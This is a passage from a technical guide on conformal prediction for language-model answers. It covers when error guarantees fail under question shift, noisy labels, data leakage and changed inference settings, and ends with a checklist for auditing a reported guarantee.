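
The choice depends mainly on when the decisions have to be made and on what happens to the answers afterwards.

| Situation | Method | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers are waiting and the error level is fixed | Conformal Alignment | Average share of errors among accepted answers in a batch |
| Many answers are waiting and the level depends on the results | Zhu and Simeone's e-value method | Approximately the same, for whichever selection the user picks |
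| Answers arrive one at a time | Fixed threshold with a Clopper–Pearson bound | Long-run error rate among accepted answers, with 95% confidence |
| Someone can check several candidates | Conformal set | How often the set lacks the right answer |

Batch selection suits jobs such as checking a night's worth of generated reports. It makes good use of limited labels because it doesn't need a separate margin for an unlucky calibration set. A service that answers questions immediately should not use it with batches of one, for the reason given earlier.

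For a fixed threshold, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the safest of those compared here, provided the search for the threshold follows a list set in advance. Hoeffding's bound has no important advantage, since the Clopper–Pearson bound takes almost no time to compute. LEC accepts more answers and may be reasonable where occasional violations are tolerable, but a team should first test it on many random splits of its own labelled data.

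If no threshold keeps the error rate within the limit, it can help to loosen the limit, improve the score or use a more accurate model. Adding calibration questions helps only if the accepted answers are already accurate enough but the sample was too small to show it. Another option is to return a set of answers, if a person or a program can tell which one is right. This is easy with a reference book or a test suite, but a user who can't check the answers may pick the most familiar one.

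A system can also accept single answers that score above a threshold and show sets of answers for the remaining questions. The usual coverage guarantee does not carry over to those questions, because they are harder than average. The team must calibrate the sets separately, using only labelled questions whose answers score below the threshold, and must choose the threshold on different data.

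## When the conformal guarantee does not hold

A conformal error limit holds only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions, the same system answers them, and the same rule marks the answers. Any of these conditions can fail without anyone noticing, because new answers have no labels.

### New kinds of question

In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calibrated Llama 3.1 8B's answer sets on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, then tested them on 13 other subjects. The sets were allowed to miss the right answer 28% of the time, but they exceeded this limit on most subjects and missed 83% of the time in mathematics. A smaller change in the questions can also break a guarantee. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that certifies the opening steps of a model's reasoning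 as free of errors. When the method was calibrated on arithmetic problems with a 5% error limit, its error rate on GSM8K's school maths problems was 14.8%.

SConU tests whether each new question fits the calibration data before answering it. The test uses the entropy of the model's answers:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with equal or higher entropy)/(n + 1).

If five of 99 calibration questions have entropy at least as high as a new question's, its p-value is 0.06, which is below a 10% cutoff, so the system declines to answer. This screening cut the miss rate in mathematics from 83% to 15%.

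The 15% applies only to questions that passed the test, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what share passed. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the share of questions from the original source that the test rejects, but they do not prove that the sets for the remaining questions meet the error limit. They set the test's cutoff equal to the error limit. If both are 28%, the test could reject 28% of questions from the original source, while misses on another 28% all fall among the 72% that pass. The miss rate among those would then be 0.28/0.72 = 39%. In practice, screening probably lowers the miss rate, because questions with high entropy tend to be hard.

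The test also detects only unusually high uncertainty. If a model always answers "The Gangster" to a question, the entropy is zero, so the p-value is 1 and the question passes. Questions on a new subject would also pass if the model were confidently wrong about them.

A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question only if its answer set contains the right answer. This can only lower the p-value, so the test rejects a larger share of questions than its cutoff. Suppose the answer sets miss the right answer on 28 of 99 calibration questions, and these questions have the highest entropies. A 28% cutoff then rejects 56% of new questions from the same source. The paper's proof that the stricter test keeps its rejection rate within the cutoff therefore fails.

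*Beyond Surface Statistics* proposes a score intended to be more reliable when the subject changes. At each layer, the method uses the model's internal states to measure how improbable the answer's tokens are with and without the question in the prompt. If the question lowers the average negative log-probability of "France" from 3.0 to 0.5, that layer contributes 2.5. The method adds the contributions from all layers, rescales the totals for each question's samples to range from 0 to 1, and averages the result with the answer's share of the samples.

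Across pairs of MMLU-Pro subjects and five models, this score missed the right answer 11.9% of the time on average, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro. Its sets were also smaller, with 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. However, the paper does not claim to restore the guarantee, and on CoQA with Qwen2.5-7B the score missed slightly more often than SConU-Pro (22.6% compared with 22.3%). The rescaling can also give a unanimous answer a lower score than an answer with only 60% of the samples. If all the samples are identical, the printed formula sets the internal part to zero, so the answer scores 0.5, while the 60% answer can score 0.8.

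### Reweighting, filtering and relabelling

Another approach gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on 272 pairs of MMLU subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. The coverage of standard conformal sets fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and below it on more than half of the pairs for several models.

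Their method trains a classifier on question embeddings to distinguish the old questions from the new ones. It weights each calibration question by the odds that the question belongs to the new group, then uses a weighted rank to set the threshold. As a safety margin, it adds an infinite score whose weight equals the largest calibration weight.

Suppose 90 calibration questions each have a weight of 0.2 and nine each have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 63, and a margin of 5 brings the total to 68. The margin is then 7.4% of the total, which uses up most of a 10% error allowance. If it exceeded 10%, the method would return every option. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is only about 17.

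Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and made the sets modestly larger. But it needs a batch of new questions, and its guarantee has a gap that nobody can measure without labels for those questions. It also can't correct for changes in the right answers, because a question's embedding stays the same when its answer changes, as happened with "Who is the British monarch?" in September 2022.

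Filtering the calibration questions can create a mismatch between them and new questions. Some methods drop questions for which no sampled answer is right. If this removes 20% of the questions and the method then calibrates for 90% coverage, coverage on all new questions is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The 90% applies only to new questions that would pass the same filter, and checking this requires their reference answers. SConU and *Beyond Surface Statistics* both keep these questions, although in this example that rules out error limits below about 20%. Wang and colleagues add that dropping such questions narrows the range of uncertainty in the calibration set, so the set suits fewer new questions.

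The most reliable remedy is to label a random sample of the new questions. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) takes its calibration set from the same pool that the method will be applied to, so the calibration data match that pool by design. A fresh sample also tests an old threshold. If a 10% limit still holds, 100 new questions should produce about ten misses, with a standard deviation of about three. Twenty misses would be strong evidence that the questions have changed.

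### A bad group behind a good average

Suppose 90% of the answers a system accepts are to easy questions, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are to hard ones, with a 40% error rate. The average is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%.

The system meets a 6% limit on its overall error rate, but two in five of its answers to hard questions are wrong. Hard questions produce 69% of all errors. If their share of accepted answers doubles to 20%, the overall error rate rises to 9.6%, even though the error rates for hard questions and for other questions stay the same.

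Real results show smaller differences of this kind. Wang and colleagues tested Vicuna 7B on clinical questions with a 30% limit on the miss rate. The rate was 32% for sets with one answer, 38% for sets with two and 21% for sets with three.

Mondrian calibration sets a separate threshold for each group, which protects the hard questions but requires more labels. For conformal sets with 95% coverage, a group needs at least 19 questions before the method can exclude any answer. For single answers, each group needs 59 accepted answers with no errors to reach a Clopper–Pearson bound of 5%.

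If a strict threshold accepts a fifth of the hard questions, getting 59 accepted answers takes 295 labelled hard questions. When only a tenth of incoming questions are hard, finding that many by random sampling takes about 2,950 questions. A team can save work by seeking out hard questions, as long as it samples randomly within that group. Having more groups also makes it more likely that at least one bound fails. For ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, a simple correction sets each one at 99.5% confidence, which raises the minimum from 59 accepted answers to 104.

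The groups must depend only on information available when the system decides, such as the subject, the language or the model's answer. Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, form groups from the predicted answers, so a system could have separate error limits for "yes" and "no". To group questions by difficulty, which is not directly observable, a team would need a proxy, such as a classifier trained on other questions. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* adds that calibrating by group handles known differences between groups but is not a general remedy when the data changes.

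### A valid bound on the wrong label

When calibration data has noisy labels, the conformal guarantee covers only those noisy labels, as *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) points out. Suppose a method accepts 100 answers and the labelling rule marks five as wrong, which meets a 5% limit. People then check the answers and find that two of those five are right, but six of the other 95 are wrong. Nine answers are actually wrong, even though the conformal calculation is correct.

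Random labelling errors usually make a method too cautious. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests this on claims in image descriptions by flipping a random share of the calibration labels, with a 10% risk limit:

| Labels flipped | True risk | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | Below 0.1% | 77.1% |

*SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for model judges choosing the better of two responses, with up to 20% of labels flipped. This happens because most high-scoring answers are right, so random flips add more apparent errors than they remove. If four of 100 accepted answers are wrong, flipping 5% of the labels produces, on average, 4 + 4.8 − 0.2 = 8.6 apparent errors. The method then tightens its threshold.

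When a model produces the calibration labels, its errors are not random. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the answering model will mark confident wrong answers as correct, which makes a loose threshold look safe. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that users should generally feel safe with noisy labels, apart from some adversarial cases, but this is too optimistic for labels produced by a model.

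The effect of calibration error also depends on its direction. Yu and colleagues simulated a method for selecting items whose true value exceeds a cutoff, and added noise to the calibration values. Noise that raised the values on average pushed the false discovery rate above its limit, while noise that lowered them made the method select far fewer good items. Even noise that averaged zero reduced power by more than 20%.

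If the flips are random and their rate ε is known, the true error rate can be recovered from the apparent one:

true error = (apparent error − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

In the example, (0.086 − 0.05)/0.9 gives back the original 4%. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the same idea to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given. But the method assumes that labelling errors don't depend on the input once the true label is known. ROUGE-L violates this assumption because it rejects correct answers more often when they are long.

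A team can instead calibrate the judge against human labels. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. With high confidence, the method limits the error rate among the judge's verdicts.

Even with an accurate judge, the error rate among accepted answers can be high. Suppose 3% of the judge's verdicts are wrong and the system accepts 30% of the answers. In the worst case, every wrong verdict marks a wrong answer as right and the system accepts all of these answers, which then make up 3/30 = 10% of the accepted answers. With a 5% limit on labelled errors, the true error rate could be 15%. A label audit should therefore include a separate random sample of accepted answers.

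### Reused questions and changed settings

The conformal proof requires the score to treat the new question exactly like the calibration questions. Training the score on the calibration questions violates this, because the score is then fitted to their labels but not to the new question's label.

In an extreme case, a classifier memorizes training data that includes the calibration answers, and it gives every wrong one a score of zero. With 99 wrong calibration answers, any new answer that scores above zero gets the lowest possible p-value, 0.01. The system then accepts nearly every new answer, including most of the wrong ones.

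The remedy is to use separate questions for training, calibration and testing. Splitting at random may not be enough if the data contains near-duplicates. Rewordings of the same question should go in the same part, as should all questions about the same CoQA passage. A large rise in error on unused questions from the same source suggests that information leaked between the parts.

Changing the system after calibration also voids the result, even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models with four temperatures and three levels of quantization, which means storing a model's weights with less precision to save memory. They ran each model with 4-bit weights at temperature 0.5, and calibrated it under each of the twelve combinations. These are the average coverages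 with a 90% target:

| Dataset | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (text classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The Normandy example shows why a lower temperature reduces coverage. At temperature 1, Denmark has a probability of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.2 includes it in the set. At temperature 0.5, its probability falls to 0.09 and the same threshold excludes it. When the right answer is the model's second choice, lowering the temperature can remove it from the set. Raising the temperature tends to make the sets too large.

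Quantization made the failures worse in some cases, but the averages don't isolate its effect, because nine of the eleven mismatched calibrations also used a different temperature. Pooling calibration data from all twelve combinations did not solve the problem, and coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 68.6%. Pooling guarantees coverage only on average over the mixture of settings, not for the setting in use.

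Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried computing a threshold for each combination and using the loosest one. This keeps the guarantee for every combination tested but makes the sets larger. If the new settings are known, recalibrating is better. The old questions and reference answers can be reused, but the new system must answer the questions, and someone has to label any free-text answers.

Replacing the model can also make the guarantee fail. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines methods that delete doubtful claims from long answers. When the threshold was calibrated on GPT-4's claims, the factuality of Qwen3-4B's answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. In another test, the researchers replaced a quarter of the claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. Adding enough falsehoods to the calibration set brought factuality back to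 the target, but many more answers then lost all their claims.

### Calibrating without labels

Labels are expensive, so a method that doesn't need them is attractive. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, calibrate on the model's responses alone. They turn each response into a vector of length 1 and compute

atypicality = 1 − √(sum of squared cosine similarities to all m responses, itself included)/√m.

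In the Normandy example, if identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, each France sample has an atypicality of 1 − √(3/5) = 0.23, and the Denmark sample has 1 − √(1/5) = 0.55. The method accepts a new response if its atypicality is below a threshold calibrated on earlier responses.

The guarantee is that the next response will pass with at least the stated probability, such as 95%. Passing means the response is typical of what the model produces, not that it is correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the guarantee still holds because every response is typical.

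Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee correctness from unlabelled responses alone. Two datasets could have identical questions and responses, but the reference answer could be France in one and Denmark in the other. A method without access to the reference answers must make the same decisions on both. If it accepts only France, every answer it accepts is correct on the first dataset and wrong on the second.

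Pang and colleagues also describe an alignment step that connects typicality to factual quality. It uses reference answers during calibration to measure how far each response is from the truth, but new responses need none. The step is meant to ensure that the worst responses it keeps are less wrong, by a chosen margin, than the worst ones it drops. The improvement is only relative, so most of the kept responses could still be wrong. The theorem also requires that a stricter setting never turn a pass into a fail. This comparison doesn't ensure that, because dropping several good responses can shrink the difference.

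In experiments on NQ-Open, the version without labels accepted 89.0% of responses against a target of 95%. Pang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to small groups of very similar responses. On every dataset, the rejected responses were further from the references than the accepted ones, but the researchers had added noisy outliers, which may have made bad responses easier to spot. Typicality could still be useful for monitoring. If far more than 5% of new responses fail a 95% threshold, something has probably changed, and the team should label a new sample.

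### Checking a reported guarantee

Someone judging a published or commercial guarantee can ask for the following:

1. **The data split.** Different questions should have trained the score, set the threshold and measured the error, with near-duplicates kept together. The report should give the source and date of the questions, as well as the model version, prompt, temperature and quantization. The error limit should predate the results.
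2. **A label audit.** People should have checked a random sample of accepted answers without seeing the automatic labels. To support a 5% limit, they need to check at least 59. An audit of all answers together could miss errors concentrated among the accepted ones.
3. **The error over repeated splits.** Look for the average and the spread. With 250 questions for calibration, 250 for testing and a 10% limit on misses, conformal sets should have a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. SConU's authors treated variation of this size as a sign of anomalous data, but their 2.9 points for one model on health questions is close to what chance predicts. Repeated splits of one dataset can expose a faulty method, but they are no evidence about new kinds of question.
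4. **The share of answers accepted.** A system can meet almost any limit by rejecting nearly everything. The equivalent figure is the average size for answer sets, and for shortened answers it is the share that still contain a claim. If a screening test removes questions first, the share should include them in the total.
5. **Results by group.** Each important group needs its own error rate and number of accepted answers. Two errors in ten answers is a 20% error rate, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so a group that small can neither confirm nor rule out a problem.
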